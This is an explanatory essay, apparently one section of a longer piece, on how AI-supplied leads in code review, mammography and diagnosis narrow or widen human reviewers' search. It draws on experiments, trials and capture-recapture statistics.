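Code review is a routine check in which developers read a colleague's proposed change, often called a pull request, and comment on problems before it goes into the product. AI has become a normal part of it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers and found that 93% had seen an AI bot comment on changes they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI for review themselves. Some use it purely for leads. Of the 996 who described how they used it, 25% said it helped them decide which changes to concentrate on.

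Human reviewers also seem to be commenting less. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), their comments per thousand changed lines have fallen in open-source AI research projects, for both human-written and AI-written code.

### An experiment with planted defects

In an experiment published in November 2024, 29 professional developers reviewed small Java or Python programs in which researchers had planted defects. Each developer reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition, and the researchers analysed 72 reviews, 24 per condition.

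Some reviews started from the code alone. Others started from a review that GPT-4 wrote when simply asked to review the program in detail. The rest started from a review that listed every planted defect and nothing else. The researchers wrote that review, had ChatGPT rephrase it and told the developers it was generated automatically. Developers could keep, edit or delete any comment in the review they started from, and add their own.

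| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Review naming every planted defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues the reviewer kept | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted defects in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Distinct lines the whole group commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time in minutes | 42 | 56 | 57 |
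| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviewers who started from the GPT-4 review reported about four more issues on average than those who worked unaided. But they kept 7.1 of GPT-4's 8.8 issues and added only about 4.7 of their own, compared with 7.7 for unaided reviewers. Some of that drop is harmless, because reviewers don't need to write up a problem that is already on the list.

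The results for planted defects are more worrying. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of them on average, and the final reviews contained a median of 50%, the same as without AI. If the reviewers had kept GPT-4's correct comments and found half of the remaining 58%, matching the unaided rate, they would have ended up with 71%. Instead, they seem to have found about one in seven of the defects GPT-4 had missed. This figure is rough because it compares an average with a median, but it is the experiment's closest measure of how often reviewers missed defects that GPT-4 hadn't flagged.

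The result is also uncertain because each condition had only 24 reviews. For a defect that an unaided reviewer finds half the time, the estimated chance of finding it with GPT-4's help ranges from about 33% to 67% in the researchers' statistical model. So GPT-4 may have helped or hurt somewhat, but a rise to 71% is just outside that range.

The researchers concluded that the GPT-4 review had biased the developers' behaviour. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 and the developers found the same easy defects. If the developers would have caught everything GPT-4 caught anyway, combining its 42% with their 50% would still give 50%, even if they searched just as hard as before.

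A comparison on real code makes that less likely. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) collected 739 comments in which human reviewers had asked for changes to 240 pull requests, then had ChatGPT review the same pull requests. ChatGPT recommended about 2.4 times as many changes as the human reviewers but identified only 10% of the problems they had raised. These were ordinary review comments, many presumably about matters of taste, so the overlap was probably higher for planted defects. Still, if a model and a person tend to find such different problems, a reviewer with both lists should usually find more than a reviewer with only one.

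### The same number of lines, but the same lines

The locations of the comments are better evidence of narrowing. Each review covered about as many lines of code with GPT-4's help as without it, but together the reviewers who started from GPT-4's reviews commented on 371 distinct lines, 23% fewer than the 484 covered by unaided reviewers. For one Java program, the researchers mapped three reviews from each condition. The unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places where neither of the others had commented, and those with GPT-4's help raised three such issues.

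Of the 371 lines, 181 drew no comment in either of the other conditions. GPT-4's leads therefore changed which lines got attention, as well as reducing the total number that did.

Reviewers may have read a line carefully and left no comment because they found nothing wrong with it, so these figures probably understate what each group examined. It is harder to say whether they exaggerate the difference between the groups. A reviewer who has just checked nine comments from GPT-4 might read the rest of the program carefully and feel there was little left to add.

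GPT-4 is now an old model, so its 42% is very weak evidence of what current tools would find in programs this small. The review that named every planted defect is a better guide to working with a strong tool. Reviewers who were given it kept essentially all of its comments and reported essentially all of the defects. Unaided reviewers and those with GPT-4's help reported that many in only 12 of their 48 combined reviews.

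The complete list also seems to have displaced very little of what reviewers would have found themselves. Each program had about four planted defects. An unaided reviewer reported 7.7 issues, of which roughly two were planted defects and nearly six were other issues. Reviewers who started from the complete list added 5.6 other issues of their own. Four correct comments may leave people more time and patience than nine comments of mixed quality. But this group also covered fewer distinct lines than the unaided group (407), so even a short and accurate list may have made the reviews more alike.

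In practice such a tool wouldn't be complete, and its users couldn't tell if it were. The condition shows what happens when the leads contain everything important, but not how well people look for the one serious defect that an otherwise excellent model has missed.

### More minor issues, no time saved

Two developers who had not taken part rated how serious the issues were, from 1 (no need to fix it before approval) to 3 (a showstopper). The planted defects averaged 2.2, the extra issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's extra issues averaged 1.6. In one typical comment, GPT-4 called a function's logic sound but suggested adding explanatory notes. In the same kind of program, it missed a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16, which makes every result above 7 wrong.

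The two raters agreed only moderately, and the gap between 1.8 and 1.6 is small. However, the planted defects were clearly more serious than the rest, and GPT-4's help made no difference on them, even though a manager who counted issues per review would have seen a 53% improvement.

The AI reviews didn't save time either. Reviews that started from one took about 14 or 15 minutes longer on average, although the times varied so much that the difference wasn't statistically significant. Reading and checking somebody else's comments takes time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a similar effect at Meta, which ran a randomised trial of a tool that wrote a fix for each problem a reviewer pointed out. Reviews took longer when reviewers could see the fixes, because they felt responsible for checking them. The delay disappeared when the tool collapsed the fixes.

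Confidence hardly differed between the conditions, with a median of 4 out of 5 in all of them, so GPT-4's list didn't make people noticeably surer of their work. Their confidence also didn't indicate what they had missed, since reviewers who had typically found half of the planted defects were about as confident as those who had reported all of them. The researchers recommend using an AI review as a further check after the manual one.

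### One comment from a colleague

An earlier experiment found almost the opposite. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) tested whether a comment from another reviewer distracts people from other kinds of bug. In the experiment, 85 developers reviewed a short Java change with three bugs, two of one kind and one of another. Half of the developers saw a comment that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. If comments distract people, those developers should have found the second similar bug more often and the unrelated bug less often.

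In one version, the comment was about a missing check for an empty value, which would make the program crash. Developers rarely look for this because they expect whoever calls the function to have checked already. Of the 21 reviewers who saw the comment, 13 found the second bug of that kind, compared with 2 of the 17 who didn't see it. In the other version, the comment was about a logic mistake, which developers look for anyway, and seeing it made no significant difference.

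The comments did not significantly reduce the number of people who found the unrelated bug either. Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments work as reminders and that there is no reason to hide them.

The first half of that conclusion is well supported, and it matches the fault-tree results, where people hardly allowed for causes that nobody had shown them. The evidence for the second half comes from small groups. After the comment about empty values, 67% of developers found the unrelated bug, compared with 82% of those who saw no comment. After the comment about logic, 59% found it, compared with 64%. Both differences are consistent with narrowing, but either could be due to chance. Spadini and colleagues argue that even a much bigger sample would have shown a trivial effect, but a drop from 82% to 67%, if real, would matter to a company that depends on the review.

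Two differences between the experiments could explain their seemingly conflicting results. A single comment takes a minute to read and leaves reviewers nearly all of the work, whereas nine comments look like a finished review. The helpful comment also named a kind of bug that people neglect, while GPT-4 mostly supplied more of what reviewers could already think of. Neither experiment tested a single AI comment about a neglected kind of bug, or nine comments from a colleague, so we can't say how much it matters that one set of leads came from an AI.

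### AI comments in daily use

AI leads can raise the number of bugs people find. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to criticise code that other models had written. These critics caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review code. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs.

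That is a good result for anyone whose alternative is an unaided contractor. But the reviewers seem to have mainly filtered the critic's output. If they had also found many bugs the critic missed, the combined total should have been higher than the critic's, unless they discarded a similar number of correct comments.

Working reviewers are much more selective about AI suggestions than the developers in the GPT-4 experiment, who kept about 80% of them. In *Impact of LLM-based Review Comment Generation in Practice*, Olewicki, Da Silva and colleagues (2024) gave 59 reviewers at Mozilla and the games company Ubisoft a tool called RevMate, which suggested comments on real changes. Over six weeks and 587 reviews, the reviewers accepted 8.1% of the suggestions at Mozilla and 7.2% at Ubisoft, and marked another 14.6% and 20.5%, respectively, as useful tips.

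The models were similar, so the difference probably comes from the setting. RevMate's users knew their own code and had to choose to show a comment to a colleague. In the experiment, GPT-4's comments were already in the review and stayed there unless someone deleted them. The 80% is therefore not a good measure of how much developers trust AI.

AI comments may narrow a review even when reviewers accept few of them, because a reviewer has to look at the code a comment refers to before finding that the comment is wrong. RevMate added a median of only 43 seconds per change, which leaves little time for distraction, but Olewicki and colleagues did not measure what reviewers found elsewhere in the code.

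About 80% of RevMate's comments concerned how the program functioned, but reviewers accepted only about 5% of those, compared with about 18% of its suggestions for tidying up the code. As with GPT-4's low-severity issues, this shifted the AI's contribution to the final review towards minor matters.

RevMate also stopped showing a suggestion to other reviewers once someone had accepted or rejected it, so two people reviewing the same change did not work through the same list. This unusual feature should help reviewers, as a group, keep examining a broad range of issues.

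AI comments also cover a narrower range of subjects than people's. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations and found that over 95% of the AI comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements. Developers adopted 16.6% of the AI's suggested changes and 56.5% of the human ones. Besides pointing out defects and suggesting improvements, human reviewers asked what the code was for, discussed how to test it and shared knowledge about the project. If reviewers who start from an AI list stop asking such questions, nobody may notice when a change runs without errors but does the wrong thing. The conversations can't show whether that happens, because they don't include what people would have written without the AI.

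Other tools direct attention without writing a review. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) presents one called Spotlight, which points reviewers to regions of a file based on the kinds of concern that human reviewers act on. This should reduce pointless comments, but it is also likely to send reviewers to the kinds of problem they already notice. In the experiment by Spadini and colleagues, a comment was valuable when it raised a kind of problem that reviewers didn't already notice.

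Meta gives every change a score for how likely it is to cause an incident. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomised trial on more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%. The system assigned an extra reviewer and warned code authors who tried to go ahead without that person's approval. Reviewers commented more and authors revised more. The share of changes that ended below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45%.

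So an AI-suggested lead can make a review more thorough when it also brings in extra reviewers. However, the trial measured safety mainly by the same AI score that had selected the changes, and that score would have missed any defect the model can't recognise, both before and after the review. The trial also covered only the flagged changes, and the additional reviewers may have had less time for the other 95%.

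Code reviewers' attention is uneven even without AI. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) analyzed 330,343 pull requests and found that the odds of any given file getting a comment fall by about 8.7% with each additional file in the change, and by about 60% with ten more files. In an earlier experiment with 106 developers and students, participants were more likely to find a bug if its file came early in the list. An AI's risk score is surely a better reason to read a file closely than its position in the list.

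The GPT-4 experiment badly needs repeating with a current model and more people, but newer experiments have mostly studied other questions. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) lists several, including one in which 385 developers judged code revisions labeled as written by a human or an AI. That experiment tests whether people trust AI code but doesn't show where they look for faults in it. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still called for controlled studies of automation bias among people who review AI-written code.

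### When two reviewers agree

A team also has to decide when it has reviewed enough, and visible comments are a poor guide. *Does Order Matter?* reports that files with comments did not necessarily have fewer hidden bugs, even though teams often treat comments as a sign that somebody has checked the code. Agreement between reviewers looks like better evidence, because if two people search the same program and find almost the same defects, there may not be many left.

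Capture-recapture turns that reasoning into an estimate. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch another batch later. If most of the second batch are marked, the population is probably small.

Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, explain how this works for software. Suppose Ana finds n1 defects, Ben finds n2, and m of them are on both lists. Ben has found m of Ana's n1 defects, which is a share of m / n1. If he finds the same share of all the defects in the program, the total must be n2 divided by that share:

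estimated total = n1 × n2 / m

The estimate of about 17 defective conversations with the coffee-ordering agent came from this formula (15 × 9 / 8).

The formula depends on Ana and Ben searching independently, meaning that Ben is no more likely to find a defect if Ana found it. If both start from the same AI review, he is much more likely to find the defects she found.

Suppose a program has 40 defects, and Ana and Ben each find 20. If they search independently, Ben should find half of Ana's 20, so they have about 10 in common, which gives the correct estimate of 20 × 20 / 10 = 40. Now suppose an AI review correctly names 16 of the defects. Ana and Ben both accept all 16, and each finds another four among the remaining 24. Each still reports 20, but they now share the 16 plus an expected 4 × 4 / 24, or about 0.7, of the defects they found themselves.

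| | Independent searches | Same 16 leads for both |
|---|---|---|
| Defects each reviewer reports | 20 | 20 |
| Defects on both lists | 10 | 16.7 |
| Different defects found | 30 | 23.3 |
| Estimated total | 40 | 24 |
| Defects that seem to remain | 10 | fewer than 1 |
| Defects that do remain | 10 | 16.7 |

Shared leads have made the review worse while making it look complete. The two reviewers have found about seven fewer defects than before, but the estimate implies that they have found nearly all the defects. Neither reviewer was careless, and both lists are accurate.

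The numbers are invented, but the shares of 40% and 50% are close to those in the GPT-4 experiment, where the AI review included 42% of the planted defects and the final review included 50%.

Much weaker dependence can also mislead. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) simulated three rounds of sampling, each with about an even chance of catching any individual. The only flaw was that the second round had a 60% chance, instead of 50%, of catching individuals the first had caught. The three rounds together caught 87.5% of the population, but the estimated share was 95.4%, so less than 5% appeared to be missing when 12.5% was.

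People who applied capture-recapture to software knew about the independence condition from the beginning. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, by Briand, El Emam and colleagues, describes the method's first use for inspections, in which the inspectors searched separately before meeting to compare notes. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (2006) calls independence a simplifying assumption and offers a model that doesn't require it.

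Researchers have disagreed about how often inspectors violate the independence assumption. One analysis of data from a large experiment found no evidence that inspectors' results depended on each other. A later study found some dependence in most of the published datasets, and the estimates were less accurate where the dependence was stronger. The inspectors in those studies shared at most a document and a training course. Two reviewers who edit the same AI draft share more than that, which is reason enough to suspect dependence without a statistical test.

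The estimates tend to be too low even when inspectors work alone. Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on requirements documents that professionals at NASA had inspected individually, without meetings. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and some substantially underestimated the number of defects. One reason, as with the coffee-ordering agent, is that some defects are hard for everyone to see. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that unmet assumptions led to underestimates. Shared leads lower the estimate further.

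The method can still be useful for small teams. El Emam and Laitenberger studied inspections with two inspectors and found that a suitable estimator led to better decisions than never reinspecting, provided that its assumptions roughly held.

A team that has already shared an AI review can still estimate the number of defects outside the AI's list by excluding everything on it. Ana and Ben each found four defects of their own, with 0.7 in common on average, and 4 × 4 / 0.7 is about 24, the true number. This only works if they recorded which findings were their own, and if the AI's list didn't steer both of them towards the same parts of the remaining code. The counts are also so small that two people who each find four of 24 defects have none in common about 46% of the time, in which case the formula fails because it divides by zero.

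## Computer marks and suggested diagnoses in medicine

Researchers can record where radiologists look on a scan, which gives a closer view of their search than code comments, which don't show everything a reviewer read. Researchers can also use old scans of patients whose biopsies or later check-ups settled whether they had cancer, so they know what each radiologist missed.

In most of these studies, the leads are marks on a scan. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks each region of the image that might contain a tumour. The radiologist decides whether each marked region is worrying and is also supposed to examine the rest of the image. The best-studied use is breast screening, in which radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) from large numbers of women, nearly all of them healthy.

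According to *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, a typical eye tracker shines infrared light at the reader's eyes and uses the reflections to calculate where on the screen they are looking. Eyes rest briefly on one spot and then jump to another. Researchers draw a circle around each resting point, or fixation, to represent the area the reader could see well, then calculate the share of the breast inside the circles. This share is a rough measure of individual breadth because it includes spots the reader looked at without paying attention and leaves out anything they checked from the corner of an eye.

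### Searching for a T among Ls

The simplest experiments used artificial images and people with no medical training. In *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?* (2012), Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe had 47 people look for targets in noisy images. For some of them, a simulated CAD system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the harmless shapes. When the marks showed where a target might be, people with CAD did better overall, but they missed unmarked targets more often than people without it. They also examined a smaller share of the image.

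In another version, the marks helped people decide what a shape was rather than where to look. People again examined less of the image, but this time they did not miss significantly more of the unmarked targets.

Half of the images in that work contained a target, a far higher share than in screening. *Worse in real life* (Drew, Guthrie and Reback, 2020) therefore compared common targets with rare ones. According to a news report on the study, AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, thirty students looked for two lines that formed a perfect T among Ls and badly formed Ts. A target appeared in half of the images in some blocks and in a tenth in others. The students were much less likely to find a target if the software had missed it, and the drop was larger when targets were rare.

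The students may have stopped searching once they had checked the marks, or they may have seen an unmarked T and wanted more evidence before reporting it. Drew and colleagues suggest the second explanation, which would be a failure of judgement. If targets are usually marked, a missing mark is a reason to doubt that a shape is a target.

In a further experiment, 31 new students saw the software's assessment of a region only after they had clicked on it. The software's misses then had no effect on the students' own. But the software helped only slightly, and only when targets were rare, perhaps because software used this way can't draw attention to a target the student hasn't noticed. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* also notes that Drew and colleagues compared each way of showing marks with showing no marks, but did not compare the ways with each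 other.

Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found a similar problem with mammograms: people were more likely to misjudge a mass that fell outside the software's mark. Strong enough warnings can reduce the problem. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, told participants about the software's drawbacks before they began. A mild warning made no difference, but a stronger one with fuller instructions made people rely less on the software, including when cancers were rarer.

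### Cancers the old software left unmarked

Professional readers of mammograms showed the same weakness with the first generation of CAD. A British trial had found that the software made no net difference to how many cancers readers detected. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, followed up that trial using a test set with unusually many of the software's failures. Twenty readers judged 60 cases with the software's output. Thirty of the cases were cancers, and in half of those the software had marked either nothing or the wrong place. Another 19 readers judged the same cases without the software.

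The readers with CAD detected significantly fewer cancers than the unaided readers, and the gap was widest for cancers the software had failed to mark correctly. The two groups were made up of different people, so some of the gap could reflect differences in skill. Alberdi and colleagues recorded readers' decisions but not their eye movements, so the result can't show whether readers never looked at the unmarked cancers or looked and dismissed them.

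Patient Care Online gives figures from another experiment with old CAD. Radiologists detected 63.2% of cancers without the software and 62.0% with it, which looks like no effect at all. Splitting the cancers by whether the software had marked them shows a different picture:

| | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Marked cancers that radiologists missed | 17.3% | 16.9% |
| Unmarked cancers that radiologists missed | 62.6% | 69.9% |

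The left-hand column shows that the marks did so little good because the software mostly marked cancers that radiologists could already see. The cancers it missed were hard for people too, and radiologists with the software missed more of them than radiologists without it. Other results suggest that the effect also depends on the reader. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the British trial and found that CAD slightly helped weaker readers with easy cancers but hindered the best readers with difficult ones. The best readers had the most accuracy to lose on difficult cancers because they could find them without help.

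Older computer-aided detection (CAD) software was disappointing in ordinary practice. Fenton and colleagues studied 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002. Patient Care Online reports that they linked the software to more women being called back and more biopsies, with uncertain clinical benefit.

### Eye-tracking with current AI

Neural networks have since replaced that software. Developers train them on large numbers of scans, and the networks both mark regions and score how suspicious each region, and often the whole examination, looks. A clinic can use the scores to decide which scans need a second radiologist, as well as to show a radiologist where to look. According to Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, US regulators had cleared more than 1,100 AI devices for radiology by 2026.

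In July 2025, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues published *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a study of how AI support affects the way radiologists search mammograms. Twelve breast-screening radiologists from ten institutions each read mammograms from 150 women, 75 of whom had cancer, both with and without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
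| Accuracy (AUC) | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Cancers missed | 18.3% | 12.8% |
| Healthy women wrongly judged suspicious | 11.0% | 8.9% |
| Share of the breast examined | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Time spent looking at the region with the cancer | 4.4 seconds | 5.4 seconds |
| Reading time per woman | 29.4 seconds | 30.8 seconds |

AUC is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case. The rise in AUC and both changes in where the radiologists looked were statistically significant. The decrease in missed cancers fell just short of significance.

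This is narrowing in the strict sense, since the same radiologists examined about 14% less of the breast with the leads than without them, though they also became more accurate. Experienced radiologists ignore most of a mammogram, so the share they examined was already small, and the drop from 11.1% to 9.5% could mainly reflect fewer glances at healthy tissue. They didn't look at the cancer any sooner with the marks. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes an earlier British study of colon scans in which marks did draw readers to growths faster, but reading took longer.

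The system's design may have protected the radiologists' own search, because the AI's marks appeared only when they pressed a button. Gommers and colleagues, quoted by Hall (2025) in *Mammography Study*, suggest that radiologists first searched as usual, then pressed the button and looked at the flagged regions along with some others. If so, each reading began with a short independent search.

The totals in the table combine cancers that the AI marked with cancers it did not, so they can hide losses on the unmarked ones, as the total for old CAD did. A smaller study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), looked at unmarked cancers separately. Ten readers from the British screening programme judged 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, the same 60 with it. The researchers chose the cases to include many of the AI's errors: 14 cancers it had failed to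 detect and 14 healthy women whose scans it had marked.

Without AI, the median reader detected 71%, or ten, of the 14 cancers that the AI failed to flag. With AI, the median reader detected 39%, or five to six. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, and they were seeing the cases for the second time when they used AI. A second viewing should have helped them if it had any effect.

It is less clear that the AI did this by changing where readers looked. On the missed cancers, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes Taib and colleagues as saying that reduced search effort led to undetected lesions. But such a small change seems unlikely to explain why readers detected four or five fewer of the 14 cancers, unless the missing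 fixations would have landed on the tumour.

The results for healthy women suggest a change in readers' judgement. Despite the AI's false marks, the median reader correctly cleared 39% of these women with AI and only 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's scan on which the AI marked three spots but scored them only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the AI, and two did with it. The low scores seem to have reassured them despite the marks. Readers who become more reluctant to call anything cancer will clear more healthy women and miss more unmarked tumours, even if they search the scans in the same way.

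The remedy depends on why the overseer missed something. An overseer who never looked at a region needs a reason to look there, but one who looked and took the lack of an AI mark to mean nothing was there needs to know how often the AI misses things.

### The Swedish screening trial

These experiments contain far more cancers and AI errors than radiologists see in a clinic. The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI under ordinary conditions. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software first scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious regions for the radiologists.

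Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Gommers also led the eye-tracking study. The table combines the final results with the trial's earlier figures for cancers found and workload, which Sánchez (2026) brings together in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

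| | Standard screening | Screening with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | – | 44% fewer |

An interval cancer is one diagnosed between two screenings, or within two years of the last one, after screening found nothing. Counting interval cancers is the closest any of these fields comes to directly counting problems in unflagged material. Nobody has to reread the scans that the AI and the radiologists passed, because many of the cancers they missed eventually cause symptoms. The count isn't exact, since some interval cancers start or become visible only after the scan.

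If the AI's leads had caused radiologists to overlook many dangerous tumours elsewhere, interval cancers should have increased. They were 12% less common in the AI group, though the uncertainty ranges from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Fewer of them were invasive (75 versus 89) or large (38 versus 48). The trial's planners had decided beforehand to accept any rise below 20%, so the result rules out a large increase in missed cancers but does not establish a decrease.

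The increase in cancers found is better established, but its value is harder to judge. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other 1.2 would presumably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others may have grown too slowly to ever cause harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

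MASAI also can't show how the marks affected radiologists' search, because in the AI group the software both marked the images and determined which scans got a second reader. Radiologists may have missed more unmarked tumours, as they did in the study by Taib and colleagues, but found enough additional marked ones to make up for it. That would still be a good result for patients overall, though not for the women with unmarked tumours.

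One way to avoid the problem is to hide the marks from the radiologists. In another screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a meeting for discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading. The AI could add cases to the discussion, but it could not draw a radiologist's attention from one part of an image to another.

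### Colonoscopy, with the marks and then without

Marks on live video have also helped doctors find more problems. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 685 patients in which software marked possible growths as the camera moved. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. Most of the additional adenomas were small. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the rate rose from 20.3% to 29.1%.

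Doctors who get used to such marks may search less well without them. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced the software. Among patients examined without AI, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. Patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, so differences between them could explain some of the fall. If doctors did get worse at searching unaided, comparing people's work with and without leads will make the leads look better over time.

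### A list of possible diagnoses

A mark shows a doctor where to look in one image. A general practitioner (GP) with a new patient has to choose which questions to ask. That choice depends on which illnesses come to mind, so the fault-tree problem arises here too. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014) point out that doctors think of a few diagnoses within seconds of meeting a patient, and that these determine what information they gather and how they interpret it.

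In the study, 297 British GPs each assessed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or shortness of breath. Every case had one correct diagnosis (ovarian cancer, for example) and a more common illness that explained some of the symptoms (irritable bowel syndrome). The GPs read a short introduction, asked for any more information they wanted and gave a diagnosis.

One group of GPs saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions. The list came from an existing computer system and was checked by two of the researchers, who were also GPs. It had 17 entries on average, in random order, and stayed on screen for at least 20 seconds. Another group gave a diagnosis first, then saw a list of other illnesses they had not ruled out. The remaining GPs saw no list.

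GPs who saw no list of suggested diagnoses were right 63% of the time. Those who saw a list early were right 69% of the time, or about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients. Those who saw a list late were right 65% of the time, which was not reliably different from having no list. The early list helped with both easy and difficult cases, and experienced GPs did no better than others.

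Kostopoulou and colleagues found no difference between the groups in how many questions GPs asked or how long they took, so the early list presumably led GPs to ask about different things or to recognise what an answer meant. For example, a GP who has just read "ovarian cancer" may ask a woman with bloating about her family history instead of asking more about her diet. Counting questions can't show this, so the evidence that the list widened the search is indirect.

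The experiment favored the lists in one respect, because they always included the correct diagnosis. It did not test lists that left it out, although omissions misled people in the fault-tree experiments. The result also complicates the advice to withhold leads until the end. Although late cues did no harm in the memory experiments, late suggestions helped little here, probably because many GPs had already decided on a diagnosis.

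### Doctors who disregard the AI

Doctors often ignore an AI's leads, and leads that are ignored can't narrow a search. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the AI's predictions did not on average, although the predictions contained information that could have helped. The radiologists gave too little weight to the predictions and too much to their own impressions.

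The radiologists also failed to allow for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. When an AI and a radiologist read the same X-ray, they will often agree because both are responding to the same shadow, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent readers. Shared leads make capture-recapture estimates unreliable for much the same reason. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can correct their errors, it is usually better to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist than to both.

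A randomised trial with GPT-4 had a similar outcome. Fifty doctors worked through written cases. Sánchez reports that those with access to the model scored a median of 76% for their reasoning, against 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why doctors with access to the model scored so much lower than the model alone.

These results seem to contradict the evidence of automation bias, including a study in which 27 radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram. The most experienced radiologists chose the right category 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. However, the radiologists had first read ten cases in which every suggestion was correct. How much weight people give a lead probably depends on what they have seen the tool do, and the same person can trust it too little on one case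 and too much on another.

In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods tested an AI that warns of imminent emergencies in hospital patients. They had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assess ten past cases. Different versions of the tool gave a prediction, highlighted patient data to explain it, or did both. With every version, participants did better than usual on cases where the AI was most accurate and worse on cases where it was most misleading.

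Highlighting the data behind a prediction lets a nurse check the evidence, which a bare prediction does not, but it is also a lead that directs the nurse to particular readings. If the AI wrongly concludes that a patient is stable and highlights the normal readings, a nurse who checks only those will find no sign of the error.

### When marks and lists help

Much of the difference between the good and bad results comes from how often the tool misses something. Suppose a tool leaves a share m of the cancers unmarked. Readers gain g percentage points on the marked cancers and lose l points on the unmarked ones. They find more cancers overall only if:

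(1 − m) × g > m × l

Taib and colleagues chose their cases so that the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers (35%), and readers lost 32 points on those 14. To offset that loss, readers would have needed to gain more than 17 points on the other 26. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested a recent AI on Norwegian screening data, and the software gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. If it left the other 6.5% unmarked and readers again lost 32 points on them, a gain of just over 2 points on the rest would offset the loss.

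The same software gave its top score to only 44.5% of interval cancers, but radiologists had already missed all of these cancers, so relying on the software could not have made them miss more. A tool that can point out nearly half of them could be very useful. An accurate tool can therefore be worth using even if readers depend on it heavily. However, the people overseeing other kinds of AI rarely know m, and a tool that finds 93.5% of familiar faults may find few unfamiliar ones.

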